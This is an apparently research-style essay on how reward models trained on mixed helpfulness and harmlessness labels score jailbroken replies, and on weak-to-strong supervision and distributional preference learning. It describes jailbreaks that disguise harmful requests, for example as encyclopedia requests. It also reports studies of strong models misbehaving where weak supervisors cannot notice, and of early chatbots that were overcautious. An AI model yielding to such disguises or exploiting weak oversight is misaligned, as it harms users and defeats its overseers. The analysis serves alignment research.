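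GPT-3.5 followed instructions modeled on those Anthropic had given its crowdworkers, and it wrote out its reasoning before each choice. For helpfulness, it picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, it picked the more harmful reply, and the researchers reversed the label.

When GPT-3.5 judged by the same objective as the original crowdworker, the two agreed 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic's own researchers had also agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, so GPT-3.5 was roughly as good a stand-in as another person would have been.

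That much disagreement affects what a reward model can learn. Suppose each comparison has a right answer under the stated objective, and the person and the machine make independent mistakes equally often. Agreement of 63% then means that each is right about three times in four. When both objectives favor the same reply, that reply wins about 75% of the labels instead of all of them. When the objectives conflict, the labels still split 50 to 50, so these pairs stand out less than they would with careful labelers.

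Relabeling also tied the objective to the type of labeler. On provocations, people gave the harmlessness labels and GPT-3.5 gave the helpfulness labels, while on innocent requests these roles were reversed. The 63% figure covers only cases where people and GPT-3.5 used the same objective, so it doesn't show how well GPT-3.5 judged the helpfulness of an answer to a harmful request. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to avoid harmful content, and if some of that caution affected its helpfulness labels, the real helpfulness share on provocations was below 0.5. The two objectives also overlapped in the instructions, which listed replies that are "inappropriate and unhelpful" as examples of harm.

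### Why jailbreak prompts are the test

An explanation of jailbreaks proposed in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) motivated the choice of test. Many jailbreak prompts set a chatbot's helpfulness training against its harmlessness training, so that refusing looks like a failure to help. The chatbot then sometimes puts helping first and produces the harmful content. Hadfield-Menell describes jailbreaks the same way in *Preference Learning in Alignment* (2023), a short talk on the work with Siththaranjan and Laidlaw. The explanation covers only one class of jailbreaks.

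Siththaranjan and colleagues go beyond the original explanation. They argue that a reward model trained without a record of which objective produced each label may give a harmful answer a high score because the answer is so helpful. Reinforcement learning then passes that preference on to the chatbot. Even if each label's objective were recorded, a chatbot would still have to trade one objective against the other, and a jailbreak prompt could exploit a bad trade-off.

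To build the test, they took ChatGPT's and Claude's replies to the jailbreak prompts in *Jailbroken*, where each reply was already labeled as good or bad behavior. They kept the prompts on which one chatbot behaved well and the other badly, which gave 187 pairs of one safe and one jailbroken reply. A reward model's jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which it scores the jailbroken reply higher.

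This selection leaves out prompts that fooled both chatbots and prompts that fooled neither. The two replies in a pair also come from different chatbots, so a reward model that happens to give higher scores to one chatbot's style could do well or badly for reasons unrelated to harm.

### Three reward models

The reward models were versions of Llama-2-7B, Meta's openly available language model. One trained only on comparisons labeled for helpfulness, one only on comparisons labeled for harmlessness, and one on both. The single-objective models went through their data twice and the combined model once, so all three got about the same amount of training. Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured helpfulness accuracy, the share of ordinary test comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the reply that crowdworkers found more helpful.

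| Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Pairs out of 187 | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 98 | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 7 | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 47 | 68.2% |

The pair counts follow from the percentages. If the pairs are independent, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the first jailbreak rate and 6 for the last, so the gaps between the three models are much too large to be due to chance.

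Adding helpfulness labels to harmlessness labels made the reward model useful on ordinary requests, where the harmlessness-only model did no better than chance. It also raised the jailbreak rate from 3.7% to 25.1%. Compared with the helpfulness-only model, the combined model halved the jailbreak rate and lost only 4.4 points of helpfulness accuracy. The loss was probably small because the two objectives rarely conflict on ordinary requests. Harmlessness labels on those requests are mostly unrelated to helpfulness, so they add noise that weakens the learned preference but doesn't often reverse it.

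In Anthropic's earlier experiment, by contrast, training only on harmlessness pushed helpfulness accuracy well below chance. All of its harmlessness labels came from provocative prompts, where an evasive reply usually wins, and a model that learns to favor evasive replies will do badly on innocent requests. The relabeled data also included harmlessness labels on innocent requests, where evasion has no particular advantage. This is the most likely reason for the difference in results, though the model sizes and labelers also differed.

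The helpfulness-only result is odd if jailbreak prompts really set helpfulness against harmlessness. A refusal gives the user nothing they asked for, so a model trained only on helpfulness labels should prefer the jailbroken reply almost every time, but it did so in barely more than half the pairs. The jailbroken replies may often have been poor answers, the labels may have been too noisy, or GPT-3.5 may have been too cautious when judging helpfulness. The instructions also asked for honesty and politeness, and a refusal can be honest and polite.

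The helpfulness-only model preferred the jailbroken reply in 98 of the 187 pairs and the harmlessness-only model preferred it in 7, so they disagreed on between 91 and 105 pairs. Both scored the safe reply higher on at least 82 pairs. If the 7 are among the 98, and the combined model follows the other two whenever they agree, then it sided with helpfulness on 40 of the 91 pairs where they disagreed, or 44%.

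The 44% is about what one would expect from labels split evenly between the objectives, but it isn't a test of the Borda count. With w at 0.5, the Borda rule favors the jailbroken reply when the two replies are more places apart in the helpfulness ranking than in the harmlessness ranking. Checking this would require ranking the other candidate replies to these prompts, which nobody did. A reward model that averaged a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score could also produce 44%. Siththaranjan and colleagues reasonably use the Borda result to explain the 25.1%, but the evidence for the rule comes from the proof and their synthetic test.

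### Hidden objective or bad balance?

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training one reward model on labels for two competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a reward model trained on an even mix gives the higher score to many more jailbroken replies than one trained only on harmlessness. Some of that increase would occur with any training that gives weight to helpfulness, even if every label were marked with its objective.

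One could separate the two effects by putting the scores of the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models on a common scale, averaging them with equal weights and testing the average on the 187 pairs. If it preferred about 25% of the jailbroken replies, the balance between the objectives would explain the result, and recording each label's objective would help only by letting the developer choose a better balance. If it preferred far fewer, hiding the objective would also be contributing to the problem. The researchers mention combining separate models as an option for developers who know each label's objective, but they report no jailbreak rate for it. They also report no rate for a model trained on the original labels, which would show how much the relabeling raised the rate.

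*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) comes closest to an experiment that varies how much the prompt reveals about the objective. It reuses the relabeled data and changes the share of comparisons in which the objective matches the type of prompt, from 1.0, as in Anthropic's original data, to 0.5, where the prompt reveals nothing. Its reward models are small networks trained on text representations from Llama-3-8B, a newer model than Llama-2-7B, with five random seeds at each setting. Because these reward models receive the objective as an input, the experiment can test whether a model learns two objectives separately when the prompts are misleading, but not how it merges them when it isn't told which objective applies.

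*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses the same jailbreak test, again with Llama-2-7B. Its figures for the ordinary reward models match the original results to the decimal, so they were almost certainly carried over and add no independent support. The paper also compares other ways to fit the last layer of a reward model to the combined labels. One method samples many reward functions in proportion to how well each fits the data under the Bradley-Terry model, then averages their scores. Its jailbreak rate was 28.3%, close to the ordinary model's 25.1%. The paper's own method keeps a varied set of reward functions, each of which does well on comparisons that others get wrong, and averages their scores. Its jailbreak rate was 17.6%, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. The jailbreak rate therefore depends on how a developer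 fits the labels as well as on the labels themselves. Distributional preference learning, another way to fit them, gives each reply a spread of scores.

### What the test leaves out

The 25.1% figure comes from scoring replies that other chatbots had already written. Siththaranjan and colleagues expected that a chatbot trained with such a reward model would produce the jailbroken replies that the reward model scored higher, but they did not train one. Anthropic had found in 2022 that training a chatbot with a reward model can considerably change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

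In that work, reinforcement learning on mixed data at first produced chatbots that were too cautious. They recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, and gave the same exaggerated answers to anything even slightly sensitive. Anthropic's researchers thought this happened because a model can score well on harmlessness just by recognizing harmful requests and refusing them, whereas being helpful takes skill. Their chatbot had reached the top harmlessness scores while its helpfulness could still improve. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the overcaution, and their later chatbots were very helpful and much less harmful than ones trained on helpfulness alone.

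The data collection method made the problem worse, because each provocative conversation continued from the reply that the crowdworker had picked as more harmful. After the first turn, the data therefore had few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request, such as explaining the problem and trying to talk the user out of it. In the earlier example, a reward model trained on this data would learn a lot about scoring the full answer and the blunt refusal, but little about scoring the refusal that offers an alternative.

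Most later studies of mixed labels also examine only the reward model. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss on human helpfulness and harmlessness labels, then examines how the two objectives appear in the models' behavior and inner workings. It leaves out reinforcement learning by design.

The experiment also had no weak labeler. Half of its labels came from people and half from GPT-3.5, which was more capable than the 7-billion-parameter model that learned from them. No single labeler mixed the objectives either, because the researchers told GPT-3.5 which one to use each time and did the mixing themselves. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) studies alignment with weak language models, and one of its test datasets combines 34,873 helpfulness and 35,908 harmlessness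 training comparisons from Anthropic's data. But it combines them without relabeling, so a strong student could again work out the objective from the prompt.

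## Which balance does a strong student take from a weak labeler?

The balance a strong student takes depends first on how a developer turns the weak labeler's verdicts into training labels. The earlier jailbreak example shows this effect. J is the full harmful answer, R is the refusal with a useful alternative, B is the blunt refusal, and w is again 0.6. The figures for these replies follow from the idealised Borda result and aren't measurements.

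### Every label or only the majority

If the labeler switches between objectives and the developer keeps every label, the student again ranks R first, with Borda counts of 0.633 for R, 0.567 for J and 0.300 for B.

If the developer shows each pair to the labeler many times and keeps only the majority verdict, J wins every recorded comparison. The counts become 0.833 for J, 0.500 for R and 0.167 for B, so the student ranks J, the harmful answer, first.

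J overtakes R once it beats R in two thirds of the labels. If each training label is the majority of three verdicts, J beats R in 64.8% of labels, so R stays on top. With five verdicts, J beats R in 68.3%, which is enough to put J on top.

Majority voting is a common way to clean up labels, and it works well when the minority verdicts are mistakes. With a switching labeler, however, the minority verdicts come from the other objective. With enough votes, the ranking follows only the objective with the larger share, which is helpfulness if w is above 1/2 and harmlessness if it is below. A language model labeler can have the same effect without voting if it uses deterministic decoding. A developer who chose that setting to make the labels reproducible could end up with a student that prefers J.

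### When the labeler is a reward model

In weak-to-strong experiments on preferences, the labeler is usually a small reward model that has merged helpfulness and harmlessness before it labels anything. At w = 0.6, it gives R a slightly higher score than J.

The developer can record the weak labeler's judgments as hard labels, which show only which reply scored higher, or as soft labels, which give the Bradley-Terry probability for the score gap, such as 42% for J over R. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for reward modeling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and derives the soft-label loss as the average loss over labels drawn at random with the recorded probability. Over many examples, a soft label of 42% therefore has the same effect as 42 hard labels for J and 58 for R.

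| Labels the student trains on | J over R | J over B | R over B | Student's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict of a switching labeler | 60% | 60% | 100% | R, J, B |
| Majority of three verdicts | 65% | 65% | 100% | R, J, B |
| Majority of five verdicts | 68% | 68% | 100% | J, R, B |
| Majority of very many verdicts | 100% | 100% | 100% | J, R, B |
| Soft labels from a weak reward model | 42% | 78% | 82% | R, J, B |
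| Hard labels from a weak reward model | 0% | 100% | 100% | R, J, B |

With soft labels, the student can match all three probabilities exactly by copying the weak model's scores, so training does not push it toward anything else. The 42% looks like an ordinary near tie between two replies of similar quality, and the labels no longer contain the original verdicts, which no single set of scores could fit. Showing the weak model the same pair twice would not recover them, because it returns the same score each time.

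Hard labels preserve the weak model's ranking but exaggerate its preferences. At w = 0.6, the weak model prefers the refusal, R, by 58% to 42%, but hard labels mark R as the winner every time, and only the penalty on large scores stops the student from widening the gap without limit. At w = 0.7, the weak model would score J about 0.16 above R, which implies a 54% preference for J, and hard labels would mark J as the winner every time. Since reinforcement learning acts on the size of the gap as well as its sign, a student trained on hard labels could push a chatbot much harder towards J than the weak model's own scores would.

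A weak reward model also changes which pool of replies sets the threshold. When the student trains directly on a switching labeler's verdicts, the threshold depends on the replies in the student's own training data. When a weak reward model supplies the labels, they already fit one consistent ranking, so the student reproduces that ranking whatever other replies it sees. The threshold then depends on the replies the weak model trained on, and a developer who filtered only the student's data would not change it.

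### Does a more capable student aim elsewhere?

The best-fitting scores depend only on the label probabilities, not on the student's size, so a larger student can only get closer to them. Burns and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy. With unlimited data, a student that simply fits weak labels should imitate its labeler perfectly and recover none of the performance gap.

Students beat their labelers in practice because they train briefly on limited data and don't fit every label. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found small gains in reward modeling with models from the GPT-4 family. Students usually recovered about 10% of the accuracy gap between the labeler and the same student trained on ground-truth labels, and almost never more than 20%. When the labeler was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose early in training, then fell before the student had seen all the data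 once, as the student began to fit the labeler's errors. Even so, larger students agreed with the labeler less often than smaller ones did.

That experiment is roughly suited to testing the balance. One weak reward model labeled comparisons from a mixture of the datasets that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, and one student learned from those labels. But the results give only one accuracy for the whole mixture, which a student could raise by judging harm better, judging helpfulness better, or shifting its balance between the two towards the balance in the correct labels.

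*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes which of a labeler's errors survive in a student that learns by squared error, for example by fitting a linear layer to fixed features. In the simplest version, the student can represent only some patterns. It inherits the labeler's errors within those patterns, filters out the rest, and adds its own error for any part of the truth it can't represent. In one example, the labeler has an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 if the labeler's largest error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6, worse than the labeler's, if it lies inside.

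If the labeler leans too far towards helpfulness, a strong student probably won't filter out that error. Whether a reply answers or refuses the request is one of its most obvious features, and a strong language model can surely represent it, so a consistent preference for answering is easy to inherit. Scattered misjudgments about which of two chemistry answers is more accurate follow no simple pattern and are easier to lose. If that is right, the student could become a better judge of both helpfulness and harm than its labeler while keeping the labeler's balance between the two. This is an inference from a theory about a simpler kind of student, and Li and Cai don't study preference labels in the setting they analyse.

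Their theory also suggests one way that capability could shift the balance. For a linear student, training on a weighted blend of several labelers' scores gives the same result as training a separate student on each labeler and blending the students with the same weights. The same algebra applies to one labeler whose score is a weighted blend of two objectives. In an invented example, the labeler weights helpfulness at 0.6 and harmlessness at 0.4. A modest student reproduces the helpfulness score at 90% of its proper size but the harmlessness score at only 50%, because harm is subtler. Its blend is then 0.54 to 0.20, which gives helpfulness 73% of the weight. A stronger student that reproduces the two scores at 95% and 90% has a blend of 0.57 to 0.36, or 61% helpfulness. A stronger student could therefore end up closer to the labeler's own balance than a weaker one. The argument depends on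 linearity, which fine-tuning a whole network breaks, as Li and Cai acknowledge.

They also prove that weak labels and the student's outputs aren't always enough to tell whether the student has improved on its labeler. In their counterexample, two situations have identical inputs, weak labels and students, but the student's squared error is 1 higher than the labeler's in one and 3 lower in the other. Telling them apart requires some correct labels. Likewise, a developer can't tell whether the balance has become better or worse just from finding that a student disagrees with its labeler on many conflict pairs.

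Some training methods are designed to let the student overrule the labeler. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues replaces the weak label with a mixture of that label and the student's current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, the prediction gets up to 75% of the weight. On language tasks with a right answer, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest labeler and the strongest student.

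On a conflict pair, the same formula would make the balance depend mostly on the student's existing lean, with little influence from the labeler. With the soft label of 42% for J over R, a student that currently leans towards J gets a training target of 0.25 × 0.42 + 0.75, or about 86%. A student that leans towards R gets 0.25 × 0.42, or about 11%. This may be an improvement over following the labels if the lean from the student's earlier training is sensible.

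### A different share for each kind of prompt

So far we have treated w as a single number. If the labeler's share varies with the prompt, a student that can distinguish types of prompt can learn a share w(x) for each type. Reward models trained on Anthropic's original data seem to have done this. A student's capability could matter most in this case.

If the labeler gives helpfulness a share of only 0.1 on requests it recognizes as harmful, the Borda counts are 0.800 for R, 0.467 for B and 0.233 for J, and R wins easily. If it mistakes a disguised harmful request for an ordinary one and uses a share of 0.9, the counts are 0.767 for J, 0.533 for R and 0.200 for B, so J, the harmful answer, wins. A labeler that is strict about harm in general therefore still rewards the harmful answer on the prompt written to get around its standard.

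The share the student learns then depends on how it groups prompts. Suppose that of every 100 training prompts, 70 are ordinary, 24 are openly harmful and 6 are harmful but disguised, for example as requests for an encyclopedia article. Ordinary prompts have a share of 0.9 and openly harmful ones 0.1. If the student can't tell two kinds of prompt apart, it learns one average share for both. The table gives the share it would apply to disguised requests and the reply it would rank first.

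| How the student groups the prompts | Labeler fooled by the disguise | Labeler not fooled |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.71, J first | 0.66, R first |
| Disguised with ordinary | 0.90, J first | 0.84, J first |
| Disguised with openly harmful | 0.26, R first | 0.10, R first |
| All three kinds apart | 0.90, J first | 0.10, R first |

If the labeler recognizes the disguised requests, the student needs to recognize them too, so a more capable student is safer. A student that confuses them with ordinary requests would learn the wrong standard, even though the labeler used the right one for all six in the hundred.

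When the disguise fools the labeler, the best student recognizes the harm and treats all harmful requests alike. It applies the labeler's strict standard where the labeler failed to, which is what researchers hope weak-to-strong training will do. A student that also notices the labeler's leniency toward encyclopedia requests learns that leniency too and ranks J first, so greater capability can help and then hurt. Burns and colleagues raise a similar worry. They warn that future models, having trained on so much human writing, may be very good at predicting what humans will think and say. Such models may therefore reproduce the errors of human supervisors more easily than the students in their experiments reproduced the errors of small models.

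This argument rests on reasoning rather than experimental results, and the table simplifies a good deal. It assumes that every prompt involves the same conflict between J, R and B, but a full answer to an ordinary request is usually harmless. Grouping disguised requests with ordinary ones would therefore favor full answers even more than the table implies.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse a related problem in which the mix of examples changes between the labeler's training and the student's. Their standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so the background predicts the animal, and the minority of photographs with the "wrong" background are easily misclassified. The weak labeler's features heavily mix animal and background, while the strong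 student's keep them partly separate. The labeler learns from correctly labeled data with one share of minority examples, then labels new data with a different share for the student.

If a minority group makes up the same share of the labeler's training data and the student's prompts, the student always outperforms the labeler once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can vanish even with unlimited labels. Disguised harmful requests could be such a minority. A weak labeler may have learned from data with very few of them, while a developer worried about jailbreaks adds many to the student's prompts. According to the theory, this could reduce the student's advantage unless the labeler learned from a similar mix.

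The comparison has limits. Liu and colleagues prove their result for linear regression and test it on synthetic problems and on image benchmarks such as Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water backgrounds. The background should never affect the answer in their setting, whereas the type of prompt arguably should affect how much harmlessness counts relative to helpfulness, and the difficulty is that the labeler can misread the type.

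### When the labeler judges harm badly

A labeler can also shift the balance by being bad at one of its objectives. Suppose it still judges by helpfulness 60% of the time and makes no mistakes when it does, but when it judges by harmlessness, it can't tell which reply is more dangerous and picks at random. J then beats R in 80% of labels, which is the 60% based on helpfulness plus half of the remaining 40%. J also beats B in 80% of labels, as does R. The Borda counts are 0.700 for J, 0.500 for R and 0.300 for B, so J comes first, even though the labeler judges by harmlessness as often as before.

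With the other figures unchanged, J overtakes R as soon as the labeler's harmlessness verdicts are right less than 87.5% of the time. If its helpfulness and harmlessness verdicts are equally unreliable, the gap between R and J narrows but the order stays the same. A difference in reliability tilts the balance, and a weak labeler may well have one, since checking that a reply answers the question is often easier than working out whether the answer would help someone make a weapon.

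A strong student that knows which replies are dangerous might learn the general rule from the labeler's correct verdicts on familiar dangers, and so avoid the labeler's errors on unfamiliar ones. This may not hold when the student also learns from helpfulness labels that conflict with that rule. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment. Its main objective was harmlessness, with labels from a weak model. In the setting most like mixed training, the student also learned from 4,000 correctly labeled helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's data.

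They first trained each student on the weak harmlessness labels alone. They then trained it again with the helpfulness comparisons added, and counted the harmlessness test pairs that the first version had ranked correctly and the second got wrong. They call this loss the conflict tax. A further measure gives the share of the loss that fell on pairs a strong model understands and the weak model doesn't:

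deception score = (lost pairs known to the strong model but not to the weak one) / (all lost pairs).

They trained a version of each model on correct labels, and counted a pair as known to a model if that version gave the correct reply a probability of at least 0.75.

The experiments used weak and strong models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, with 4,000 weak labels for training and 4,000 pairs for testing. A second, artificial conflict replaced the helpfulness data with an extra training signal that pushed the student further towards the harmful reply whenever the student already preferred that reply. In the reward-modeling experiments, all the scores were around or above 0.2 in both kinds of conflict, and some exceeded 0.5, mostly when the weak model was the smallest GPT-2. The scores were higher when the strong model was more capable and lower when the weak model was more capable.

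Yang and colleagues interpret this as strong models deceiving weak ones by misbehaving where the weak model can't notice. But the score measures only where the errors occur, not what causes them. A simpler explanation is that a student is most easily pushed into errors on pairs where its weak labels gave it little confidence.

The paper's own example fits this explanation. A user asks how to steal electricity from a utility company. The weak model, trained on correct labels, gave the safe reply a probability of 0.43, and the strong model trained on correct labels gave it 0.99. The student trained only on weak harmlessness labels gave it 0.53, just above even. Adding the helpfulness data lowered this to 0.30, a shift of about 0.97 towards the harmful reply on the log-odds scale, where scores add. If the student had started at 0.90, the same shift would have left it at 0.77, still correct.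 The student ends up near 0.5 on pairs that the weak model doesn't understand, so a modest and uniform pull towards helpfulness would cause most of its new errors there.

This doesn't fully rule out deception. As the strong models improved, the scores grew faster than the share of test pairs that the strong model knew and the weak one didn't, so the growth in that share alone can't explain the trend. But each result comes from a single training run, and a stronger student's near ties may be more concentrated among those pairs. For the question of balance, the cause matters less than where the effect appears. Adding helpfulness labels reduced the weight of harmlessness most noticeably on requests whose danger the weak labeler couldn't assess.

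The students in the reward-modeling experiments were trained on the weak model's probabilities, which showed where it was unsure. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiments with methods that train the chatbot directly on preferences, including DPO and the newer, related SimPO. They gave these students only hard labels and found the same pattern. They then removed every harmlessness label on which the weak model was wrong or less than 75% confident, and the scores did not fall reliably.

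In the three-reply example, this filter would remove the comparison that shows how the weak labeler balances helpfulness and harmlessness. The weak reward model is 58% confident that R beats J, 78% that J beats B, and 82% that R beats B, so a 75% cutoff drops the first comparison and keeps the other two. With hard labels, the student then learns from this example only that J and R each beat B, and the order of J and R depends on other prompts, including the helpfulness data. Soft labels preserve the order because R's margin over B is larger than J's. This may be part of why filtering didn't help in SimPO, but nobody has tested it.

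Deception scores were consistently lower, though still well above zero, when the weak model first trained an intermediate model, which then labeled data for the strong one. This is most likely because the intermediate model is confident about more of the harms, so the strong model's training labels include fewer near ties.

The experiment did not test one labeler with two objectives, because the helpfulness labels were correct and came from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues mention that the same weak model could supply both kinds of label, but leave that to future work. A weak model's helpfulness labels would contain errors too, so training on them might reduce harmlessness less. Whether the student would still favor helpfulness overall depends on which objective the weak model judges worse. The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons also came from different datasets with different kinds of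 prompt, so a student could have inferred the objective from the prompt. The conflict tax shows that the two objectives still interfered.

### Will the balance carry over to new prompts?

A student may face prompts very different from its training data, and jailbreak prompts are deliberately unusual. Le and colleagues measured how well weak-to-strong reward models transfer to a different dataset with the same stated objective. They trained a separate set of models on each of three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets. A small Llama or Qwen model labeled the data, and a larger, 8-billion-parameter model from the same family learned from the labels. They tested each student on all three datasets for its objective, with three random seeds per result.

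These are the average accuracies for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences collected by Nvidia researchers:

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic's helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labeler | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Strong student trained on weak labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

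On its own dataset, the student beats its labeler, but on Anthropic's helpfulness data it is barely better than chance. A strong model trained on correct labels from the helpfulness data scores 72.6%.

Most of the students' shortfall comes from the difference between datasets, and only a small part comes from the weak labels. Averaged over all the transfers, students trained on weak labels scored 6.37 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the target dataset. Students trained on correct labels from their own source dataset still scored 5.22 points below that model, so the weak labels account for the remaining 1.15 points.

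Transfer between harmlessness datasets can depend on direction. The Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data scored 92.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 89.3% for a strong model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's correct labels. In the other direction, a student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 64.2% on Anthropic's data, compared with 72.5% for a strong model trained on that data.

No model in this study learned helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the results don't directly measure a balance. But they make it unlikely that a balance learned on one set of prompts holds on another. If one objective carries over well to jailbreak prompts and the other becomes noise, the first will determine most of the rankings, whatever share it had in training. A student could therefore learn the labeler's w exactly and still behave on jailbreak prompts as though w were much higher or lower.

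Surface features such as length could produce the same effect. Le and colleagues report that the preferred reply was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in the helpfulness datasets, but in only 34% to 43% of pairs in the harmlessness datasets. A student trained on both might learn a crude rule that longer replies are better on harmless-looking prompts and shorter ones on harmful-looking prompts. If a jailbreak prompt were disguised as a request for an article, a student following that rule would prefer a long, complete and harmful answer to a short refusal. Le and colleagues didn't test for this rule, and they caution that their datasets differ in prompts, writing style and labeling policy, so their results can't be attributed to any single difference.

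Their own training method, which penalizes the student when its internal representations move far from those of the original pretrained model, reduced the average shortfall on other datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points and nearly removed the part due to weak labels. The confidence loss reduced the average shortfall only to 6.27 points. Neither method is designed to preserve a balance between objectives. In one setting, a Qwen student trained with the penalty on HelpSteer3 still scored 2.6 points below its weak labeler on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the labeler scored only 59.4%.

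## Can distributional preference learning show that the labels were mixed?

Distributional preference learning (DPL) gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed it as a way to detect hidden context. The range should be wide if the labeler's opinion of a reply depends on which objective it is using, and narrow if the reply scores about the same on both. A shortage of data isn't supposed to widen the range, so the range for a disputed reply should stay wide even with unlimited labels.

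### Two ways to represent a range

In the mean-and-variance version, the network has two outputs per response. One is the mean score μ. The other passes through the function log(1 + e^x), which keeps it positive, and becomes the standard deviation σ. Scores for the response then follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The predicted chance that response a beats response b is the chance that a random score for a exceeds an independent random score for b:

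P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss on a label that favors a is −log of this probability.

If every response had the same σ, this would be almost the Bradley-Terry model, with a slightly different curve. When σ can vary, training can fit split labels by raising σ as well as by narrowing the gap between the means. A 60 to 40 split requires a gap of about 0.25 times the combined deviation √(σ_a² + σ_b²), so a gap of 0.25 with a combined deviation of 1 fits as well as a gap of 2.5 with a combined deviation of 10.

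The categorical version fixes ten score levels, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The network has ten outputs, which a softmax function turns into a probability for each level. The predicted chance that a beats b is

P(a preferred to b) = Σ_i Σ_j p(i|a) · p(j|b) · c(i,j),

where c(i,j) is 1 if level i is above level j, 0 if it is below, and 1/2 if they are the same. The loss is again −log of this probability. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small bonus, with a weight of 0.1, for spreading probability over many levels, because they found that it made training more stable.

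A categorical distribution can have two peaks, unlike a bell curve, so it suits a labeler with two objectives. Suppose J, the full harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt, has 60% of its probability at level 9 and 40% at level 2. Suppose also that R, the refusal with a useful alternative, has all of its probability at level 5. J then beats R 60% of the time, as it would with a labeler whose helpfulness share w is 0.6.

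The categorical loss depends only on the order of the levels, so replacing the ten evenly spaced numbers with any other ten increasing numbers would not change any prediction. The mean and variance of a response's score therefore depend partly on a spacing that the labels don't determine.

### The synthetic test

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried DPL on their synthetic problem, where the options are numbers between 0 and 1. Trained only on comparisons, DPL learned wide distributions for options above 0.8, where the hidden variable makes an option worth either twice its number or nothing, and narrow distributions below 0.8, so the width of the distributions showed where the hidden variable affected an option's value.

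The problem suits DPL well because each option is compared with many others, four fifths of which have a fixed value. The option 0.9 beats every number below 0.8 exactly half the time, whether the number is 0.1 or 0.7. Narrow ranges can't produce that pattern, so DPL has to fit a wide range of values to 0.9.

The test is also a weak check on the assumption that the two scores are independent. When both options are above 0.8, the same hidden variable affects both scores. If it is 1, the larger option wins, and if it is 0, the two tie at zero, so the larger option wins 75% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Independent draws from the true distributions would give 62.5%. But both options are above 0.8 in only one comparison in 25, so this error barely affects the fit.

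### Measuring hidden context with r-squared

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r-squared, a standard measure from regression:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²]).

The numerator is the variance of the mean score across responses, and the second term in the denominator is the average variance within each response's score distribution. An r² of 1 means that the response fully determines its score, and 1 − r² is the share of the variation that the model attributes to hidden context. In the synthetic problem, the true utilities give an r² of 0.34, because the variance of the means is 0.083 and the average variance within an option is 0.163. All of the variance within options comes from the top fifth of them.

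They then trained both versions of DPL on the partly relabeled helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is lowest for the mixed labels. The drop is too large to come from averaging the two single-objective values, which would give 0.83 and 0.58. This is the best direct evidence that DPL can detect mixed objectives in real conversations, though Siththaranjan and colleagues report only one value per model, with no range across training runs.

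A single r² value means little by itself. The mean-and-variance model has an r² of 0.53 on mixed labels, and the categorical model has the same r² on pure harmlessness labels. The categorical values are lower throughout, probably in part because the bonus for spreading probability keeps every distribution wide. Ordinary mistakes also lower r², because neither version has a separate term for noise, so any inconsistency widens the ranges. Pure harmlessness labels may have a lower r² than pure helpfulness labels because two polite replies to an innocent request differ very little in harmfulness.

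The researchers could compute the table's baselines because they knew which objective each label used. A developer whose one weak labeler mixes objectives without saying so doesn't know this, and so can't compute the first two rows. If r² were 0.53, the developer couldn't tell whether the labels were mixed or just noisy. r² also wouldn't give the labeler's share w.

### When the labels no longer contain the disagreement

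DPL can only find disagreement that survives in the training labels. Hard labels from a weak reward model and majority labels based on many verdicts both erase it, leaving one perfectly consistent ranking. On these labels, the fit improves as the ranges shrink relative to the gaps between means, so r² rises towards 1, apart from the effect of the categorical version's bonus. The high r² would wrongly suggest that the original labeler had used one objective.

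Soft labels from the weak reward model keep some uncertainty but don't show which reply it concerns. For J, R and the blunt refusal B, a mean-and-variance model with the same deviation for all three replies reproduces the soft labels to within half a percentage point. Fitting those labels therefore doesn't require a larger deviation for J than for R or B, even though the original labeler was split on J and certain about R against B. A developer using DPL on a weak labeler needs the labeler's individual verdicts.

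### Which of the two replies is disputed?

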